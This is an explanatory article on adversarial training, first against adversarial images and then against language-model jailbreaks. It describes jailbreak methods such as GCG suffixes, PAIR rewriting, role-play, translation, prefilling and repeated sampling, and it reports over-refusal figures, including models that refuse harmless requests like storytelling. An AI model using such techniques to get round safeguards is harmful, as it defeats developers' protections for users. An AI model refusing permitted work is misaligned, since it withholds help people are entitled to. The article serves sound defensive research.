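# Adversarial training against jailbreaks: what it achieves and why language and image models stay exploitable

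## Background: decision boundaries, adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers build inputs that make a model fail, or have a program search for them, and then train the model to handle those inputs correctly. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where a small, deliberate change to a picture can cause absurd mistakes. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use versions of it against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In both fields, adversarial training has reduced the number of successful attacks but has not ended them, and researchers disagree about why some still succeed.

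### How a classifier learns where to draw the line

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the decision boundary between two labels i and j as the set of inputs x where their scores tie, or f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0. If the two labels are "cat" and "dog", the classifier's answer changes from one to the other when the input crosses this boundary.

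Training produces this surface, starting from arbitrary weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model). A loss function measures how wrong the scores are on a batch of labelled examples, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. After many thousands of rounds, the surface runs between the examples of the two classes. The data hardly constrain its position away from those examples.

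Developers then measure accuracy on examples they held back. If the classifier gets 98 out of 100 right, that is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new inputs from the same source, but a poor guide to how it will handle an input that somebody picked on purpose. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Raising or lowering every number by a fixed, barely visible amount gives 2^3072 possible versions, a figure with 925 digits, even without counting smaller changes, while the test set contains only the original picture.

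In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that for every image they tried, in every network they studied, there was a close copy that the network misclassified and that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named these copies adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would judge it as before. One of their networks read handwritten digits with an ordinary test error of 1.54%. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

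A network can classify test inputs well and still fail on inputs very close to them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but sit close to almost every input, as the rational numbers do among the reals, though they admitted that they did not understand the matter deeply. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets, and that they arise from many tiny effects that add up.

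### A worked example

A simple linear classifier gives an image one score, s = w·x + b, where x is the image's 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1, w is a list of 3,072 weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Suppose the weights are a mix of 0.01 and −0.01, and a picture of a cat scores 0.8.

An attacker may change each value by at most ε = 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale that digital images normally use. To lower the score, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each of these changes costs the cat about 0.0003 of its score. All 3,072 push the same way, though, and the total is

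ε‖w‖₁ = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96,

where ‖w‖₁ stands for the sum of the sizes of the weights. The score drops from 0.8 to −0.16, and the cat is a dog.

If random noise of the same size is added instead, each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, and most of the effects on the score cancel. A sum of n such random changes typically grows like √n, and √3,072 is about 55, so the score typically moves by 55 × 0.0003, or 0.017, to around 0.78 or 0.82. To flip the label, the noise would have to move the score 46 times as far as it typically does, which in practice never happens.

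The attack is 55 times as strong as the noise, and 55 is the square root of the number of dimensions. This matches a result that Fawzi and colleagues proved for linear classifiers: to alter the output, a random change must be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change, where d is the number of input values. The rule also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and their estimates closely fitted several deep image networks. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), constructs a task on which even the most robust error-free linear classifier is fragile. With 2,500 input values, random noise must be at least 15 times larger than a crafted change to do the same damage. A model can therefore pass tests of accuracy and resistance to noise and still be fooled by a small crafted change.

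Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing on real data. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction for the classifier, which still leaves the digits readable to people, it misclassified 99%.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this argument on networks made up of linear pieces, as many are, by counting how many pieces a straight path through the input space crosses. The argument predicts that an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same piece. The measurements put them on different pieces, and showed more bends along the attack direction than along a random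 one. This doesn't undermine the √d rule, which needs a nearly flat boundary rather than a linear score. But linearity is at best part of the explanation for deep networks, and the theory is unfinished. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still addresses the question for the standard type of image network. The worked example shows that adding up small effects is enough to produce adversarial examples, but it does not rule out other causes.

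### Training on the worst input

If a model fails on certain inputs, the obvious response is to train it on them. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, mixing a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training set. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary inputs and gained a little, with test error on digits falling below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with only a standard penalty on large weights. Their search for adversarial examples was slow, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, a single computation that finds whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases it. Training on a half-and-half mix of clean and attacked digits cut their network's error under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

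As a control, they also trained a network on digits with random noise of the same size, and it still got 86.2% of the attacked digits wrong. This fits the worked example, since random noise almost never points in the direction that matters, and the model therefore learns almost nothing about that direction from training on it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that became standard. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. They asked for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

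min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. S is the perturbation set, the changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input. In the example above, it contains every δ whose 3,072 entries all lie between −8/255 and 8/255. L is the loss when the model f_θ receives the altered image x + δ and the correct label is y. The max picks the allowed change that gives the highest loss, a step called inner maximisation. E averages the result over all images, which gives the robust risk. The outer min is training, which adjusts the weights θ to minimise that risk. Strictly, adversarial training also means rerunning the attack against the current weights throughout training, because an image that fooled the model earlier may not fool it now.

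The formula is useful because it does not depend on any particular attack. If the robust risk is close to zero, hardly any change in S works, no matter who finds it or how. But the formula does not cover changes outside S, and nobody can compute the max exactly for a sizable deep network, so developers have to approximate it with a search.

The search that Mądry and colleagues used is projected gradient descent. One round of training on one image goes like this:

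1. **Step.** Start from a random point in the allowed box around the image. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each of the 3,072 values went up a little.
2. **Sign.** Throw away the sizes and keep the signs. Move every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. **Projection.** If a value has now strayed further than ε from the original, put it back at the limit. Then repeat from the gradient computation; on CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps, with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255.
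4. **Weight update.** Treat the resulting image as an ordinary training example with its original label, and change the weights so as to lower the loss on it.

In symbols, the search repeats x′ ← Π(x′ + α·sign(∇ₓL)), where Π is the projection, and the update is θ ← θ − η·∇_θL at the final x′, with η a small step size. (The search climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It descends on the loss with its sign reversed.)

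The last step updates the weights as if the worst change were fixed, even though that change depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this still lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the worst change is found exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues instead cited their experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout training.

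For the linear classifier one can do the whole thing by hand. Write y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, and call m = y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient with respect to the image always points along −y·w, so every step pushes each value the same way. Starting from the original image, four steps of 2/255 bring all the values to their limits and the projection holds them there. The search has found δ = −y·ε·sign(w), the same attack as in the worked example, and the margin has fallen by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training of the linear model therefore minimises

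E[ log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))) ],

which is ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ taken off every margin. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this in 2014, though the formula as they printed it multiplies the penalty by the label and so comes out right only for the positive class. For the cat, ordinary training works with a margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.37. Adversarial training works with a margin of −0.16 and a loss of 0.78, and treats the picture as a mistake that still needs fixing.

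With adversarial training, the weight update becomes w ← w + η·p·(y·x − ε·sign(w)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on the attacked image. The first term is ordinary learning. The second pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, so weights that contribute little to the score shrink away. The model has to reach its score with a smaller total of weights, since scaling them all down would shrink the score too. If 500 weights of size 0.02 could give the cat image its score of 0.8, with zeros everywhere else, the attack would lower the score by only 0.31, and the model would still label the image a cat. Once the model confidently labels even attacked images correctly, p is close to zero and the pull fades. A fixed penalty on the size of the weights does not fade, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a small one stopped their digit network from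 learning properly.

Often no linear model can classify every example correctly once an attacker is allowed to make small changes to the inputs. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a few dots that a straight line can separate. When each dot is surrounded by a small square representing the changes an attacker may make, the line cuts through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend much more, which takes a bigger network. When they trained small networks against projected gradient descent, some assigned every image to the same class. Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share still correct under a stated attack, was 45.8%.

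The 45.8% figure is an upper limit, because the search can miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that it does not miss by much. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the losses it reached lay close together with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better within the same box of allowed changes.

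### Refusal as a boundary over text

A language model generates text rather than labels. It continues a given text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a set of probabilities. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add that tendency through refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on examples where the right response to a harmful request is to decline. Some versions include attack prompts among the examples.

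The result is again a boundary that a model has learned from samples. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which deals with political prompts, describes it as a function B(x), the probability that the model refuses prompt x. Developers want B to be high on a set H of harmful prompts and low everywhere else. Training raises B on the examples in H, but the region the model learns only approximates H and can include harmless prompts nearby. The paper treats two prompts as nearby if they are on the same topic and differ only in what the user wants done.

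In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) also describe a decision boundary, with errors in both directions. A jailbreak is a harmful prompt that falls on the answering side, and over-refusal occurs when a harmless request falls on the refusing side because it resembles a harmful one. They recorded several models' internal activations for harmful prompts, harmless prompts and harmless prompts that tend to draw refusals, then reduced the activations to two dimensions. The three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters, and the harmless prompts that tend to draw refusals often lay near the border between the other two. A two-dimensional plot of a space with thousands of dimensions reveals little about the shape of that border, but it does suggest that the models' internal states encode the distinction.

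A model's decision boundary can be wrong in both directions at once, so that the model refuses some harmless requests and complies with some harmful ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both rates across 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. If the boundary were a single line that developers moved towards caution or helpfulness, models that refused more harmless requests should comply with fewer harmful ones. The paper found practically no correlation between the two rates (−0.032), although a sample of 21 models could hide a moderate relation.

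Most tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful prompt involve little mathematics. Kumari's newspaper guide, *Explained*, lists role-play, coded language and odd spellings, translation, and conversations that begin innocently and drift toward harmful requests. The guide explains that safety training may not cover every way of framing a request. Image models have the same problem, because training examples fix the decision boundary only where there are examples.

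The parallel is loose in ways that matter, however. With images, the perturbation set S is a box, so anyone can check whether a change lies inside it, and within a small enough box the correct label stays the same. With text, an attacker can rewrite a request completely or spread it over ten messages, and the only real constraint is that the answer must still be useful for the original purpose. Nobody has a definition of S that covers all of this, so the "max over δ in S" in a language model's training is taken only over the attacks its developers thought to include. Text also comes in whole tokens, so a word can't be shifted by 8/255 along a gradient, and the inner maximisation becomes a much clumsier search.

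A language model's responses can also vary randomly, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, whereas an image classifier gives the same picture the same label every time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. A fairly strict automatic judge counted no harmful answers when the model responded once to each request, but at least one for half of the requests when it responded 100 times to each. Some of the outputs were incoherent or off the subject, and a small, old model is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the result shows that for half of those requests the model was likely to refuse on any one attempt but not certain to, so repeating the request was enough to get a harmful answer.

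### Counting successful jailbreaks

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of tested harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than individual attacks. A request usually counts as a success if any one of several attempts obtains a harmful answer.

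The chance of a successful jailbreak therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 392 attempts give 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from an earlier study, which reported that its own method was better than a rival, with a success rate of 89% against 31%, after drawing 392 responses per request for its own method and one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 50 responses to each undisguised request from Llama 2 7B, with the randomness set high, and got a success rate of 83%. In another team's tests on that model, with a different judge, the best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

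Papers measure attack success in different ways. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three measures: the average over all attempts, success on any of N attempts, and success with any of several variants of an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) counts responses instead of requests, and compares the result with the rate of unsafe responses to the same prompts without an attack. This comparison is useful because if a model already answers a third of the requests without an attack, every jailbreak will seem more effective than it is.

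A person, or more often a program, also has to decide whether an answer was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the results in different ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the response contained no stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% of the time when a second language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. The attack ranked first of the eight by the first measure and last by the second. Of 50 responses they examined from one of the models, 31 were just the request translated back into English. This resolves much of the disagreement in favour of the stricter measure, although they did not check the second model's judgments against people's.

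A less crude judge can mislead as well. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge's balance of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, it measures a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Training that changes how a model words its answers can also change the judge's mistakes, which changes the score even if the model's safety has not changed. Comparing attack success rates is much more informative within a study that uses the same requests, number of attempts and judge than across studies.

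### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, such as projected gradient descent, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grading attacks by what the attacker knows predates the work on deep networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, originally 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues graded attacks this way against programs that detect malware in PDF files, which they evaded easily.

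Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can train a similar model, build adversarial examples on it, and send them to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of digits. Adversarial examples built against the first network, with the perturbations enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, caused 43% errors in the second, while random noise of the same size caused 2.7%. Adversarial training makes these transferred attacks less effective but does not stop them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was right 64.2% of the time when the attacks were built on an independently trained copy, compared with 45.8% when they were built on the network itself.

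For language models, white-box and black-box access correspond roughly to open and closed models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known attack, uses this access to choose a string of tokens to append to a request. Anyone with a copy of the model can also fine-tune it to stop refusing, which adversarial training against jailbreak prompts does not address. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such attacks from their framework because measuring them needs a different set-up. A model behind a chat page or a paid interface allows only black-box access, so attackers work with the wording of their requests. In an attack called PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rephrases the request based on the target's replies.

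### The question that divides the field

Researchers have drawn both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from similar results since the beginning. Goodfellow and colleagues ended their 2014 paper by suggesting that the model families then in use might be "intrinsically flawed", because models that are easy to train are also easy to mislead. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues wrote that robust models might be "within current reach", although their network failed on more than half of the attacked photographs.

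Applied to language models, the pessimistic reading is that adversarial training will always leave gaps, because any boundary learned from a finite number of examples will be wrong somewhere, and an attacker needs only one such place. The optimistic reading is that developers have so far trained against a narrow sample of attacks, and that a broader sample would shrink the gaps. Others care less about which reading is right than about what a successful attack gives its user and how hard it is to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, takes this approach in a framework for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, described by Kumari. The framework grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the method is to use, and how easy it is for others to discover. Society might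 tolerate a gap that lets through only a few laborious attacks that achieve little, as it tolerates locks that a skilled burglar can open.

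## How adversarial training is applied to language models

Adversarial training of language models aims to keep the model from producing harmful content, whatever prompt it receives. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) call this aim output safety in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Training therefore treats a prompt mainly as a possible trigger for a harmful answer. For image classifiers, the aim is instead to keep the label the same after a small change, because altering a few pixels in a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows.

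This changes both halves of the min-max formula. With images, the inner maximisation looks for any change that makes the correct label less likely. With language models, it usually looks for the change that makes one particular harmful answer more likely. Each training example therefore has three parts: a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ that complies with it, and a refusal y. The search solves

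δ* = argmax over δ in S of log p_θ(ŷ | x + δ),

where p_θ(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the harmful answer to the altered request.

In the outer minimisation, making ŷ unlikely is not enough, since a model can express the same harmful content in countless other ways. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, combined three terms, and most later methods use some version of the combination:

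L = log p(ŷ | x + δ*) − log p(y | x + δ*) − log p(y_u | x_u).

Minimizing the loss makes the harmful answer ŷ less likely through the away term, log p(ŷ | x + δ*), and the refusal y more likely through the toward term, −log p(y | x + δ*). The utility term trains the model to give good answers y_u to ordinary requests x_u. Without it, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. The methods differ mainly in S, which defines what the search may change.

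### Why searching over words is expensive

Searching for adversarial images takes little compute. Mądry and colleagues needed only seven gradient steps per image. The search is harder for text because tokens can't be changed slightly, as pixels can, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of swapping one token for another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes.

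Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on each candidate to find which ones help. It commonly runs for 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix. Mazeika and colleagues took 20 minutes to build one such attack against a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a small training run of 500 weight updates, with eight attacked requests in each, would need 4,000 attacks and take 1,333 hours, or almost eight weeks, on one processor.

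Using a second language model to rewrite the request, as PAIR does, also takes many queries. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still describes both kinds of search as requiring enough computation to limit adversarial training. Much of the work since 2024 has been on ways to avoid this computation.

### Training on attacks collected beforehand

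The simplest way to avoid the search is to fine-tune on attack prompts that people or programs have already written. S is then a fixed list of rewritten requests, and the loss is the toward term, sometimes with the other terms added. Because nothing searches for the current model's weaknesses, this is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Mazeika and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment of this kind with disappointing results.

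Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested this in more detail in *MixAT*, where the baseline for their own method was to train open models on harmful requests paraphrased according to 40 persuasion strategies. One of these models, Zephyr-7B, has so little safety training that it complied with 85% of undisguised harmful requests. After the training, new paraphrases of the same kind succeeded on 2.5% of requests, down from 87.5%, but GCG still succeeded on 55% and jailbreaks written by people on 57.5%. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, even the paraphrases still succeeded on 35% of requests, and GCG's success rate rose from 70% to 80%. The training cost only about $9 for Zephyr, but the model mostly learned to resist the kind of rewriting it had seen.

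### Running the search inside the training loop

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which uses GCG during training to perturb a suffix appended to the request. To avoid starting each search from scratch, it keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. Before each weight update, the program draws eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current weights, computes the loss on the results, and returns them to the pool. Over 500 updates, each attack is drawn about 22 times and receives roughly 110 steps. Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours, about a tenth of what full searches would have needed.

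GCG succeeded against the resulting version of Zephyr 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had until then been one of the hardest open models to attack. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need to include several different attacks.

They also reported that the model kept its general abilities. It scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while a comparable model scored 6.5. But *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the model refused to tell a story. The toward term had trained it to refuse the harmful requests in its training data, but nearly all of those were commands, so it learned to refuse commands rather than harmful requests. When the same requests were phrased as polite questions,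 it answered them, including the harmful ones. MT-Bench missed the problem because its questions are worded differently, and several other standard tests leave out the formatting that surrounds a user's message in a real chat.

Another way to reduce the cost is to train on shorter suffixes. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the training suffixes have to be if attackers will later use longer ones. They proved a bound for a much simplified model, a single-layer transformer with linear attention that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The attacker appends M extra examples and may shift each by a limited amount. If training used M_train altered examples and the attacker uses M_test, the worst-case error is at most

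O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴),

where N is the number of ordinary examples in the prompt, d is the number of values in each, and O(·) means "up to a constant factor". Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. It stays the same as long as M_test² grows no faster than M_train⁴, so M_train only has to grow like √M_test. Training at length 40 instead of 20 therefore compensates for an attack of length 400 instead of 100, since 100²/20⁴ and 400²/40⁴ are both 0.0625.

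The theorem concerns errors in regression and assumes that the attacker's additions don't greatly outnumber the ordinary examples. Its constants are unknown, so a developer can't use it to work out whether, say, 20 tokens are enough. Fu and colleagues therefore ran GCG training on five open language models, with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks rose with the ratio √M_test/M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffix attacks of every tested length by at least 30%. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

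The relation was much less regular for suffix attacks not used in training. Fu and colleagues also tested two attacks that don't use suffixes, DeepInception and PAIR. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, DeepInception's success rate fell from 76% to 39% after training with 5-token suffixes, to 15% with 10-token ones and to 0% with 20-token ones. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites requests, fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes but was 55% after training with 50-token ones. Training with suffixes longer than 20 tokens brought little or no further gain against PAIR.

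### Moving the search into the embeddings

A language model does not work on tokens directly. It first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Zephyr-7B), and all later computation uses these lists. Numbers can move a little, so projected gradient descent works again. Xhonneux and colleagues built continuous adversarial training on this, with the perturbation set

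S = { δ : ‖δ_i‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i },

where δ_i is the change to the embedding of token i and ‖δ_i‖₂ is its length. They set ε between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. Language models thus regain something that they lacked with text, a perturbation set with an exact definition. The drawback is that the altered embeddings usually correspond to no text at all, so nobody could type them into a chat window. Xhonneux and colleagues were testing whether a model that learns to refuse under these artificial changes will also refuse when people reword their requests.

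Suppose Zephyr-7B is in training and the next harmful request, 12 tokens long, asks for a phishing email. The training step described below uses the settings of Xhonneux and colleagues, but its probabilities are invented.

1. The program loads the request together with the opening of a harmful answer and the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that", which is the same for every request. For the unaltered request, the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.90 and the harmful opening 0.001.
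2. The 12 tokens become 12 embeddings, or 49,152 numbers. The program computes, for each number, whether raising it would make the harmful opening more or less likely.
3. It moves every number by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the harmful opening more likely: δ ← δ + α·sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ)). If an embedding has now moved by more than 7.5% of the average length, the program scales the move back to that limit.
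4. It repeats the computation and the move until it has done ten rounds. The harmful opening now has a probability of 0.30 and the refusal only 0.05.
5. Holding the altered embeddings fixed, the program computes the loss. The toward term is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 and the away term is ln 0.30 = −1.20, which makes 1.79 before rounding. It adds the utility term from a batch of ordinary conversations.
6. It changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. On the same altered embeddings, the refusal might now have a probability of 0.08 and the harmful opening 0.22, for a loss of 1.01. The program then discards the embeddings. When the request comes up again, a new search starts against the new weights.

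Training on the unaltered request would have changed the model very little, because the model already refused it with probability 0.90. The search finds a nearby point where the model fails to refuse, and the update makes refusal more likely there.

The away term can be written as log p, where p is the probability of the harmful answer. Halving p lowers log p by 0.69, whether p falls from 0.30 to 0.15 or from 0.0003 to 0.00015. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making an already negligible answer even less likely, and damage the rest of the model. Mazeika and colleagues had instead used −log(1 − p), which hardly changes once p is small. Xhonneux and colleagues tried that version but could not get a model that was both robust and useful, so they went back to log p and added cut-offs beyond which the away and toward terms barely count. Two years later, Hu and colleagues removed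 the cut-offs and found that robustness improved. There seems to be no theory for choosing between these versions.

Xhonneux and colleagues also designed a variant called CAPO that can train without ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with an unattacked, frozen copy from before training. Let h be the increase in the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful answer, relative to that copy. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², which is lowest when h equals 1/(2β), so raising h further increases the loss. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2.

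They tested four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests, using the GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks. Continuous training made all four more robust on average, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them, and MT-Bench scores fell by about one point. None of the attacks succeeded on any request against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO, though zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. As a control, they trained another model, Gemma, with CAPO but without altering the embeddings, and it became no more robust. This is good evidence that the search itself matters and that its benefit carries over to some degree from embeddings to text.

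The amount that continuous training saves over R2D2 depends on the measure used. Altering a request takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 passes for the five GCG steps in R2D2, a factor of about 128. For a complete training run, Xhonneux and colleagues give a factor of 299, but they assume 2,000 training iterations for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues described a run of 500. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training the same model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with continuous training. The gap in money is smaller than the gap in passes, probably because a processor can evaluate many of R2D2's candidate suffixes at once. Even so, a tenfold saving makes it practical to train larger models and repeat experiments.

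The claim that continuous training defends better than R2D2 is less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against their continuously trained version of Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues tested released copies of both models and found the reverse, with PAIR succeeding on 7.5% of requests against R2D2 and 42.5% against the continuously trained model. These differences are too large to be chance, even with 40 requests, so the set-ups must have differed, perhaps in the model that rewrites the requests or in the chat formatting.

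### Perturbing the internal activations

After the embeddings, a language model has a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Latent adversarial training perturbs these internal activations. If f is the part of the model before the perturbation δ and g is the part after it, the model trains on g(f(x) + δ) instead of g(f(x + δ)).

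In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a version of latent adversarial training whose perturbations are chosen to elicit a specific harmful answer. They perturbed hidden layers because earlier research suggested that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Later layers represent more abstract features, so they hoped that a perturbation there would reach the harmful ability itself instead of one way of asking for it. In Llama 2 7B, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the request's tokens. The loss trains the model away from the harmful answer and toward a harmless one. For Llama 3 8B, they preserved ordinary behaviour by penalising the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities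 on harmless conversations have moved from those of the original.

On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. The success rate of prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the answer, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests and lost 2.5 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. These are strong results, but the perturbations account for only part of them. Refusal training on undisguised requests, with the same away and toward terms but no perturbation, reduced GCG's success rate to 3.9% and prefilling's to 13.5%, though it raised PAIR's to 14.3%. The full method also perturbed the embeddings, so the Llama 3 figures do not isolate the effect of perturbing the deeper layers.

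The gain from refusal training alone seems to conflict with the control experiment on Gemma, where training without a search achieved nothing. The two teams used different models, data and losses, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Whatever the explanation, comparing with the untrained model overstates what the adversarial part contributes. A fair baseline is a model given the same fine-tuning without the attack.

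Dékány and colleagues had trouble reproducing the method. At least one of their attacks succeeded on 40% of requests to the released Llama 3 model, but on 67.5% of requests to a copy they trained themselves with the published code. On Zephyr, settings that improved robustness also noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

### Rerouting harmful representations

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train models without using attacks. They argue that attackers can find endless new prompts, but the harmful answers that developers want to prevent are much easier to list. If training can disable the internal states that lead to those answers, the prompt should not matter. This method, called circuit breakers, is not adversarial training in the strict sense because it has no inner maximisation, but researchers regularly compare the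 two.

The method needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful answers, often with the request removed, so that the model's existing refusals do not get in the way. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, along with harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The program runs each text through both a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training, then compares their internal representations. For harmful text the loss is

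ReLU( cos(r_original, r_new) ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two representations and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. At the start, the two representations are identical, the cosine is 1 and so is the loss. Training turns the new representation until it is at right angles to the old one, where the loss reaches zero and the pressure stops. For retained text, the loss is the distance between the two representations, ‖r_original − r_new‖₂, which keeps them together. The program begins with all the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts to an even split. When a jailbreak gets the trained model to begin a harmful answer, the representations it would need to continue are no longer there, and the output is supposed to turn into nonsense or a refusal.

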